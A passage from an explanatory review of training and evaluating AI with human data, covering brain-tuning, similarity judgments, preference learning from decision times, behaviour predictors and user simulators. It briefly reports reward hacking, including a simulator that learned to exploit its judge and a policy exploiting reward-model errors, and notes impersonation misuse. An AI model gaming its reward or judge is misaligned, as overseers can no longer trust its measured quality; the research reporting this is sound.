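Comparison with the permuted control isolates the effect of matching scans to text. The permuted version went through the rest of the same procedure, including extra training on a few stories, an added output, and the disruption that gradient reversal causes, any of which could otherwise have explained the losses. Merlin and Toneva also required both versions to predict words about equally well, and they left out participants for whom this failed.

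However, matching a model to brain scans brings in everything about the text that the scans reflect. Suppose activity in some region rises when people read verbs. A model that learns to hide anything predictive of that activity will be less able to distinguish verbs from nouns, so it will do worse on a test of parts of speech. The same would presumably happen if a plain list of word types replaced the scans. The experiment therefore shows that information shared with brain activity is useful for language, but not that a model needs to resemble a brain. A better test would repeat the procedure with a non-brain signal that is equally predictable from the text.

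The shuffled scans may also have disturbed the models less than the real ones. Real scans push a model consistently away from whatever predicts them, while the pushes from shuffled scans should largely cancel out. Both sets of models predicted words with similar accuracy, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

A more serious problem is that the brain-tuned and permuted versions differed in more than how the scans were matched. Only the permuted version was trained with gradient reversal, so the brain-tuned version might have done better simply because reversal harmed the permuted one. The GPT-2 results give some reason to suspect this. On the Harry Potter data, brain-tuning significantly improved brain alignment over the permuted version for only two of eight participants, yet its advantage on language tasks was as significant as in any other comparison. The study lacked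 a control model trained on shuffled scans without reversal, like the one Moussa and colleagues used for speech.

The brain-tuned version did better than the original model in four of the six experiments, and this comparison avoids the reversal problem. But the original had no extra training on the stories. The evidence that brain-tuning helps is therefore reasonably good for small speech models and more tentative for text models.

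### Teaching vision models what people find similar

Brain scans are expensive and noisy, and asking people which things seem alike is much easier. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million of these choices from 12,340 people, using pictures of 1,854 objects.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used these choices to rearrange the representations of existing vision models. A vision model turns each picture into a vector, and two pictures count as similar if their vectors are. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* are the matching pair is

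P(*i*, *j* match) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

where S is the similarity score. Suppose a tapir and a sheep have a score of 2, and each has a score of 0 with a birthday cake (invented numbers). The model then gives a probability of 79% that the cake is the odd one out. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the pair that people left together.

The researchers trained a linear transformation of the vectors to reduce this loss. One variant, which they call naive, had few other constraints. The other, gLocal, also penalises changing which pictures are close neighbours. The table gives average results for one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Five-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five labelled examples per category, and anomaly detection means spotting pictures that don't belong to a familiar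 category.

| | Agreement with people | Five-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% | 90.16% |
| Naive | 60.13% | 47.62% | 92.79% |
| gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% | 95.19% |

The two transformed models match people's judgments equally often, but their five-shot accuracy differs by 22 points. The naive transformation preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12% of pictures, while gLocal preserved it for 76%. The naive transformation grouped dogs and fish together as animals but lost fine distinctions that the model had already made well. GPT-2 showed a similar loss when researchers fitted it to reading times.

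Training on deliberately wrong choices, where the odd one out was never the picture people had picked, either had no effect or did substantial harm. This suggests that the content of the human judgments mattered. But gLocal did not consistently help models trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those models lack the concepts people use to organise objects, which would leave gLocal with nothing to rearrange.

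*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, describes AligNet, the largest project of this kind. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that a powerful model trained directly on THINGS overfits to the dataset's few pictures and forgets earlier skills. The team therefore trained only a small adapter on top of a large, frozen vision model. This teacher model produced millions of humanlike odd-one-out judgments about a million other pictures, and the team then trained other vision models on those judgments.

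Given one labelled example per category, the new models outperformed the original versions in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better on all four tests in which the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of a category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that vision models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models' uncertainty also became more humanlike. On comparisons between broad categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

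These comparisons are between each model before and after the training, so they cannot separate the effect of human judgments from that of learning from a larger model. Still, *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on other human judgments of image similarity also made models better at counting objects, finding particular objects and outlining them.

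### Robustness to attacks

Robustness includes coping with odd photographs and resisting adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model misclassify it. Since these changes don't fool people, one might expect more humanlike models to resist them.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, found only a weak link between vision models' average similarity to humans and their robustness to adversarial attacks. They attacked 118 models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods, and compared the models' robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour. The strongest attacks changed each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average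 similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only under the weakest attack. Under stronger attacks, models that scored higher on behavioural benchmarks were often less robust. Benchmarks concerned with texture and shape predicted robustness much better than the averages did.

This study compares existing models, so it doesn't show what training on human or animal data would do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites work in which training models to match recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps recognise objects, improved both resistance to attacks and agreement with people. But robustness is easy to overestimate. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven models with a component that imitates the early visual cortex, because the component interfered with the calculations AutoAttack needs.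 They suggest that the same interference may have inflated earlier reports of those models' robustness.

Robustness doesn't make a model humanlike either. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), researchers created images on which pairs of attack-resistant models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people what they saw. The people largely agreed with one another, but none of the four models matched their answers significantly better than chance.

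### Safer behaviour

Merlin and Toneva test only linguistic knowledge, though they mention that some researchers expect brain-aligned models to be safer and more trustworthy. The other brain-tuning studies measured brain prediction and speech tasks, and the similarity studies measured performance on images, including some forms of robustness. None of these studies tested whether a model tells users the truth or hides its mistakes from an overseer.

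The closest evidence comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which compares how well people can understand six vision models. Models whose broad similarity judgments are closer to people's are also more interpretable, while performance on ordinary tasks is unrelated to interpretability. Interpretability could help someone inspect a model for problems. But the study covers only six models and includes no intervention, so it doesn't show that training on similarity judgments would make a model easier to inspect.

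Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment is "full of flaws" and that perfect alignment with it may not be desirable. This matters especially if the model's job is to check people's work, because a model that shares their blind spots will miss the same errors.

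## Learning preferences from choices and decision times

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, a simpler signal than eye movements or brain scans. The computer that records each choice can also record how long it took, with almost no extra effort. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so several research groups have used decision times to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

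### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects its scores for two answers to the probability that a person picks one over the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Here *d* is the reward difference, the score of A minus the score of B. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

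The loss for each recorded choice is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores that answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if one point below.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025), this also means that if annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data can't show whether a poem deserves a higher score than a program.

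### What a choice leaves out

A choice shows which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Choosing well requires knowing how much worse the catastrophe is, not just the order of the three outcomes. The strength of people's preferences can also help reveal their order. If people like A much more than C but only slightly more than B, they probably like B more than C, even though nobody has compared the two.

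The Bradley–Terry model can recover the strength of a preference when many people judge the same pair. If 95 out of 100 pick A, the reward difference is about 3. But in the large datasets used for RLHF, people typically judge each pair only once. A single choice is compatible with any positive difference, and the loss keeps shrinking as the difference grows, so training on that choice alone would push the difference towards infinity. In practice, the neural network tends to give similar rewards to similar answers, so choices about one pair also affect the estimates for related pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary Bradley–Terry models learn something about preference strength in this way.

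Choices also become less informative as preferences get stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A skip looks the same in the data whether the customer finds the product slightly unappealing or detests it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a utility difference of 5 between two options gives a 99.3% chance of choosing the preferred one, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%, so it would take around a thousand choices to tell these differences apart.

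### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between options A and B as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The person picks A when the total reaches an upper boundary and B when it reaches a lower one.

The total drifts steadily at a speed equal to the reward difference *d*, but also moves at random. When *d* is large, the total soon reaches a boundary, nearly always the one for the preferred answer, whereas a small *d* makes it take longer and end at the other boundary more often. A cautious person has boundaries further apart, which makes their choices slower but more consistent.

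If the boundaries are at +*a* and −*a* and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*ad*))

mean time = (*a*/*d*) × tanh(*ad*)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. At *d* = 0 the mean time is *a*².

With boundaries at plus and minus 1/2, the choice probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the mean decision time is tanh(*d*/2) / (2*d*), where *d* is the reward difference. The mean time falls from 0.231 units for a reward difference of 1 to 0.151 units for a difference of 3.

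Now count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The mean choice is then tanh(*d*/2), so dividing it by the mean time cancels the hyperbolic tangent:

mean choice / mean time = 2*d*

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.462 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.151 | 6 |
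| 6 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.083 | 12 |

In the table, choices are more informative about small differences, and decision times are more informative about large ones. As the difference grows from 0 to 1, the choices change a lot but the mean time hardly changes. From 3 to 6, the choices barely change but the mean time falls by nearly half. Li and colleagues also found in simulations that decision times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

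### Estimating rewards with one response per pair

The ratio in the last column needs averages, and a typical dataset has one choice and one time per pair. A single decision may be very quick by chance, which would make the preference look enormous. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by first training two rough models. One predicts the mean decision time *t* for each pair, and the other predicts the reward difference *r*₀, for example from choices alone. They then train the final reward model, whose predicted difference is *r*, to minimise the average of

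[*Y* − (*T* − *t*) × *r*₀ − *r* × *t*]²

where *Y* is the recorded choice (+1 or −1) and *T* the recorded time. They put the boundaries at plus and minus 1, so the mean choice equals the reward difference times the mean time.

Without the middle term, this would fit *r* × *t* to the choice, and any error in the predicted time would carry over to the reward. The middle term corrects for that. If both rough models give values that are 10% too high, the version without the middle term makes the reward difference 9% too low. The corrected version is off by about 1%, because the two errors affect it only through their product.

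Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding decision times makes the error grow far more slowly. The proof assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model and all share one reward function.

Their experiments used no human decision times. The most realistic one used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text prompts. An existing scoring model, PickScore, supplied the "true" rewards, and the researchers simulated both choices and times from them. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than learning from choices alone did. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by design, so the result shows that the method uses data efficiently if that model is right, but not whether real annotators follow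 it.

### Ranking choices by speed

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that when the same annotator answers two questions in similar conditions, the faster answer probably reflects the stronger preference. It sorts each annotator's choices by speed and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. Because it compares each annotator's times only with their own, an annotator who is slow at everything doesn't appear to have weak preferences.

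For two choices, let *s*₁ be the predicted reward difference for the faster one and *s*₂ for the slower, each measured in favour of the answer the person picked. The probability of the observed order is

exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1] × exp(*s*₂) / [exp(*s*₂) + 1]

The 1s stand for an artificial item with a strength of zero, which always comes last. Including this item penalises the model for predicting that someone preferred the answer they rejected. If the model predicts differences of 3 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower, the observed order has a probability of 62%. If the predictions are swapped, the probability falls to 11%. With only one choice in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

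In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. A control with the decision times shuffled between choices did notably worse, so the improvement depended on the times.

Kaufmann and colleagues got a different result when they trained on real decision times. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair. Even when they grouped the choices by annotator and by text length, ranking them by decision time performed poorly, possibly because the workers also had to rate how strong each preference was, compare the answers on several qualities and justify their choices, all of which took time.

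Ranking the pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed worked much better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. So information about how strong a preference is helped with real text, but it came from asking several people.

Even training on random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out MultiPref data, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2.

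### Adapting to a new person

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a reward model meant to adjust to a new person without retraining. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it predicts the person's next choice from a few of their past choices.

They prove an impossibility result for a simple one-layer transformer. Its input is each of a person's choices, coded as +1 or −1, along with a list of numbers describing how the two options differ. The transformer multiplies each choice by its numbers and averages the results to summarize the person. It then converts this summary into predictions using a fixed linear rule learned from other people.

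Choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Someone who cares twice as much about everything doesn't have a summary twice as large, because most of their choices were already nearly certain. No single linear rule can correct for this for everybody. Sun and colleagues prove that, for some populations, the transformer keeps giving some people's choices the wrong probabilities, even after infinitely many examples. A linear rule does work if the average choice is first divided by the average decision time, because this ratio is twice the reward difference.

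The paper calls adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers, but the theorem does not cover so broad a claim. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices by the new person would recover their preferences. Sawarni and colleagues analyze such a choice-only method, which converges on the right answer, though slowly when preferences are strong. The theorem therefore shows a weakness in a simple way of interpreting choices, and one person's choices may still contain the missing information.

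Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-2, first on simulated people and then on real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. In the second test, a small group of participants served as new people, and the model saw 16 of their choices. The table gives the percentage of choices it predicted correctly.

| Test | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to people in training | 92.5 | 90.5 |
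| Simulated, unlike people in training | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Real, similar to people in training | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Real, held-out group | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The 7.4-point gain for the held-out group is encouraging and comes from real human timings, but with only four example choices the gain was 2.4 points. Choosing a snack also involves much less reading than comparing two long answers.

### Pooling choices from many people

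A more serious limit appears when a dataset mixes anonymous people with different preferences. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer A, with a reward difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a difference of 3. About 53% of choices will favour A, so a Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher score. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. A population in which everyone very slightly preferred A would produce the same 53%, so even an unlimited number of choices between A and B wouldn't distinguish the two populations.

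Decision times can help reveal a group's average preference because people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and times together reveal the average preference even if each anonymous person answers only once. Their proof requires everyone to need the same amount of evidence before choosing. Otherwise a cautious person with strong preferences would look like a hasty person with weak ones.

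The method was tested on 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Their true average preference is represented as a direction in a space of two features, money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from choices and decision times was about 4 degrees off, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone. Adding decision times helped only a little because choices alone already came close.

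Asking better questions may work as well as measuring how long people take to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a pair of answers, A and B, on which anonymous choices split evenly. The recorded choices would be the same whether everyone answered at random, half always preferred A and half always B, or everyone thought the answers equally good and picked one only because the form required it.

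Asking the same people the question twice identifies the lasting split, since those people never change their answers, and letting people abstain identifies the hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two measures together separate all three explanations, without any assumption about how long decisions take. They tested this only on synthetic data.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

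Measured response times include reading as well as deciding. In an example with invented numbers, a pair of short answers has a reward difference of 1 and a pair of long answers has a difference of 3. Reading adds 0.1 units of time to the short pair and 0.7 to the long one, which brings the mean times to 0.331 and 0.851. Applying the ratio to these times gives reward differences of 0.70 and 0.53, so the stronger preference looks weaker.

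Researchers can subtract an estimate of reading time, but for text, reading is a large and variable part of the total response time. In the human evaluation for *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people took an average of 73 seconds per judgment on Reddit material and 51 seconds on chatbot conversations, including the reading and a comprehension check. A gap remained after dividing by the number of words, with people spending 0.185 seconds per word on Reddit and 0.125 on the chats.

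Slow reading seems to accompany uncertainty. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare chatbot answers that stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over them. Annotators who disagreed with each other spent 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed. Variation in tiredness or text difficulty could easily hide this 7% difference in a single response.

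Rereading takes time, but annotators who reread a passage were more likely to agree with others. Someone who spends ten minutes finding a bug in a program may strongly prefer the version without it, but a drift-diffusion model would treat the delay as a sign of near indifference.

Fast choices are also ambiguous. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators often skipped the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. Skimming wasn't associated with more disagreement, so it may be a sensible way to spot a bad answer early. But annotators who skip the last paragraph can't have checked whether it is true.

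### Preferring an answer and benefiting from it

All these methods define the reward as whatever drives people's choices. Nothing in the formulas represents whether an answer is correct or whether following it will help the person.

Suppose people ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer wrongly says yes, briefly and confidently. The other correctly warns of a dangerous interaction, in a long, heavily qualified paragraph. If 73% of people choose the confident answer, a Bradley–Terry model scores it one point higher. If they also choose it very quickly, a method that uses decision times may estimate the difference at three points. That could be a more accurate estimate of what they prefer, but it would also reward a policy more for producing the dangerous answer.

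In this problem, the reward model has predicted people's preferences correctly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a separate problem, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors and the predicted reward rises while true quality falls.

The payment experiment has a milder version of the same gap. Someone who takes half the money today instead of all of it in a month may urgently need it, or may regret the choice within a week. A model could learn exactly how impatient people are without learning whether their impatience is good for them.

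Developers can ask annotators more specific questions. In MultiPref, for example, annotators judge separately which answer is more truthful. Their judgments are still opinions, though. Annotators who have never heard of a drug interaction may quickly and consistently pick the wrong answer as the more truthful one.

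## Predicting human choices and simulating users

The reward models in the previous section predict which of two answers a person will pick. Researchers have also trained language models to predict a much wider range of behaviour, from choices in psychology experiments to the next message someone types to a chatbot. These models can be used to forecast what people will do, or to simulate people for another model to practise with. A model that forecasts well doesn't necessarily work well as a simulator, so each use needs its own evidence.

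### Centaur

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, all rewritten as text. In one experiment, people learn to sort shapes into two categories. The text gives the instructions and then, for each trial, the shape, the key the person pressed and the correct answer.

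The model predicts each key press from everything before it. The loss is again −log *p*, counted only for the keys people pressed and not for other text, such as the instructions. Training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They also tested the trained model, Centaur, on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table converts each model's average loss into the typical probability, in per cent, that it gave to the choice a person made. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

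| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| Gambling task with three options | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Logical reasoning | 19 | 15 | – |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The gambling task extended a two-option task from the training data. Logical reasoning was an entirely new domain, and Centaur's result there is less impressive than its improvement over Llama suggests. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept that format, a blind guess would have given each answer a 20% probability.

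Centaur's predictions also reflect how long people take to choose. People tend to take longer when a choice is close, so Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the options in each trial. Together with differences between participants, this measure accounted for 58% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 40% using Llama's probabilities instead.

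Fitting GPT-2 to reading times damaged its language ability, but Centaur kept Llama's performance on standard benchmarks and improved it on some. Centaur's main gain is still in prediction, and Binz and colleagues didn't use it to train an assistant.

### Predicting choices without explaining them

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that this claim rests on the "ascription fallacy", concluding that a system works as people do because it produces the same outputs. Planes and birds both fly, for example, but they do so in different ways. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so its agreement with them is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce it.

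To support the argument, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main test tasks. Without training on human choices in that task, these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

Centaur did pass some harder tests. When Binz and colleagues ran it through whole experiments, feeding its own choices back in, it reproduced the range of strategies that people use, not just the average one. It also predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, much as human participants had done. These results make Centaur a more convincing imitation, but they concern only its outputs, so they don't answer the objection.

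Anyone who only wants forecasts can mostly ignore the dispute about mechanisms as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones. Two predictors that agree on every recorded choice may disagree about an unrecorded situation, and a policy trained against a predictor can produce many such situations.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, measured how much worse such predictors get on new experiments. They trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. On new people in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur once they gave it more added parameters to train.

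In their main comparison of eight models, the typical probability given to the actual choice was 58–60% for familiar experiments, whatever the model's size. (Their averages cover a different selection of tasks from the table above.) On eighteen new experiments it fell to 36–45%, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which reached 42%. So a small model is enough to forecast behaviour in familiar experiments, but neither a larger model nor fine-tuning on Psych-101 makes forecasts about new ones reliable.

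Other critics suspected that Centaur-like models rely on shortcuts, such as a participant's tendency to keep pressing the same key. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own models by replacing the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with placeholders. The models lost about 76% of the information they had gained from training and predicted worse than chance, so they must have been using those details. But the size of the drop may overstate how much they relied on them, because a model that only lacks information should do about as well as chance. Doing worse suggests that the strange prompts also disrupted its predictions.

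### What users leave unsaid

A participant in an experiment chooses from a short list, but a chatbot user can type anything and often leaves out the most useful information. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to work with a chatbot on two tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, the users privately noted why they sent messages and how they reacted to the answers. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 of these notes.

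In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. According to the notes, the user is an anxious, inexperienced traveller who finds the chatbot's checklist generic and thinks it leaves out the conference they are attending. In the next message, the user doesn't complain about any of this and only asks for a more structured breakdown.

Jin and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much of each private note the user's message conveyed. The ratings averaged 3.2 for reasons but only 2.0 for reactions. Three leading models scored about 2.5 on a similar scale at inferring the reactions from the conversation.

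When the same three models had access to the notes, the average similarity between their predictions and users' actual next messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. This improvement in prediction depends on notes that ordinary users don't write.

The notes also helped to train an assistant. Jin and colleagues found answers that had disappointed users, had a model rewrite them using the private reactions, and trained a small language model to prefer the rewrites to the originals. The small model's style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 22.5% to 48.1%. Most of that gain didn't require private thoughts, since rewrites based only on users' follow-up messages raised the win rate to 43.6%.

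The notes probably helped because people often kept their disappointment to themselves. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. But they can't reveal mistakes that users didn't notice, and writing down a reaction may change what someone thinks.

### Building a difficult user

*MIMESIS* trains user simulators with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters in three stages. In the first, each model learns from 21.2 million examples to predict the human side of conversations. In the second, it learns from *ThoughtTrace* to write a private thought before each message. The agent talking to the simulator sees only the message.

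The third stage is reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which teaches the simulator to be difficult. The developers used a language model to find 13 awkward habits in the *ThoughtTrace* conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements halfway through and refusing to answer the assistant's questions. The simulator plays a customer with one of these habits in a conversation with a support agent, and a language model grades it:

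reward = (2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5

Here *e* measures whether the habit appears, *p* whether it appears at a suitable moment, *n* whether the conversation sounds natural, and *c* whether the customer sticks to the facts of the case. The reward halves if the simulator describes the habit instead of displaying it. Early in training, the larger model did this in 41% of conversations, for example by announcing that it would now act as a frustrated customer. A third of the scenarios involve no difficult habit, so the simulator also practises being an ordinary customer.

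The developers wanted difficult simulated customers so that tests would better predict how an agent performs with real ones. They ran one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, through τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent uses software tools to help a customer. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but it succeeded between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three leading off-the-shelf models played the customer. A company that tested only on those models would expect the agent to fail about one customer in six, when it would fail more than one in three.

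The off-the-shelf models had learned to be helpful assistants, and as customers they were too cooperative and explicit. Oh and Gobet cite a similar finding from psychology experiments, that training a language model to be an assistant makes its behaviour less like people's. But skipping that training isn't enough, because with two Qwen models that the developers had not trained as users, the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. With purpose-built simulators, including *MIMESIS*, success rates were within about 10 points of the rate with real users.

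The trained simulators are still far from perfect. A language model could distinguish the larger simulator's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time. In one shopping task, a real customer who disliked sharing personal information asked why the agent needed it and then gave it, while the larger simulator kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

### Passing for a particular person

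*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* describes a simulator that imitates specific individuals. It reads some of a person's earlier messages and writes their next one. During training, a judge model compares this message with the one the person really wrote and gives a score *s* from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulator's version seems much more likely to be the real one. The reward is

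reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

so any score above 5 earns no more than a 5. The researchers added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones. They took this as a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from pairs. People chose the simulator's message 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because nobody could tell the difference, so a higher score doesn't mean greater accuracy. The 57% result suggests that the simulator had learned what people expect a human message to look like, even if the real user didn't write that way.

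The researchers warn that such a model is well suited to impersonation, including faking messages from real people and large-scale fraud. Their simulator has only 8 billion parameters, and for the chatbot conversations it used two to four earlier sessions per person, so misuse would take little computing power or data. They recommend watermarking generated text and developing detectors, but an impersonator with an open model could leave out the watermark.

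### Testing the practice partner on real people

A realistic simulator is useful for training only if the assistant that trains with it gets better with real people. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same method and graders, changing only the simulated user. They mainly compared their role-playing simulator with the same language model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

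They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person talked to two anonymous assistants at once for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. The table shows the graders' scores out of 100 when the assistants talked to each simulator, and how often people preferred each trained assistant to the original.

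| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred to original by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practice with the fine-tuned simulator gave the assistant a modest but real improvement (95% confidence interval: 54.3% to 61.8%). People also preferred this assistant to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time. Practice with the role-playing user had no detectable benefit for real people, even though the assistant's score with that user rose by 20 points.

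More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real chatbot users, each with a checklist for grading the answer. The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items, and the one trained with the simplest role-playing user satisfied 53.6%. Starting each training conversation with a real user's message and giving the simulator a personality trait, such as impatience, raised the trained assistant's score to 57.7%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did best, at 61.5%.

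Making the role-playing simulator larger brought no significant gain, while enlarging the fine-tuned one to 32 billion parameters raised the figure to 64.8%. A more capable language model can learn more from records of real users, but it isn't automatically better at imitating them.

The assistant improved mainly in clarity, detail and neutrality, with no significant change in numerical accuracy or the correctness of its code. Participants described its writing as more personal and natural, qualities that someone writing a personal statement can judge well. The study didn't test whether the assistant became more truthful or whether people could spot its mistakes.

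### An agent trained with MIMESIS

The *MIMESIS* developers trained an agent with 8 billion parameters against their larger simulator and compared it with one trained against GPT-5.5. They also tried adding a coach. After each of the agent's replies, the coach reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have responded better. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rescores the original reply word by word (strictly, token by token), giving each word a weight:

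weight = σ(5 × [log *p*(word with note) − log *p*(word without note)])

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If the note doubles a word's probability, its weight is 0.97, and if the note halves the probability, the weight is 0.03. Training then reinforces the words with high weights most. The coach turns a prediction about the user's thoughts into a detailed lesson for the agent, which never sees those thoughts itself.

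The developers tested the agents in eight environments, with nine simulators not used in training. The agents scored an average of 26.1 after practice with GPT-5.5, 29.5 after practice with *MIMESIS*, and 31.1 after practice with *MIMESIS* plus coaching. Switching to *MIMESIS* and adding coaching each raised the score with all nine simulators.

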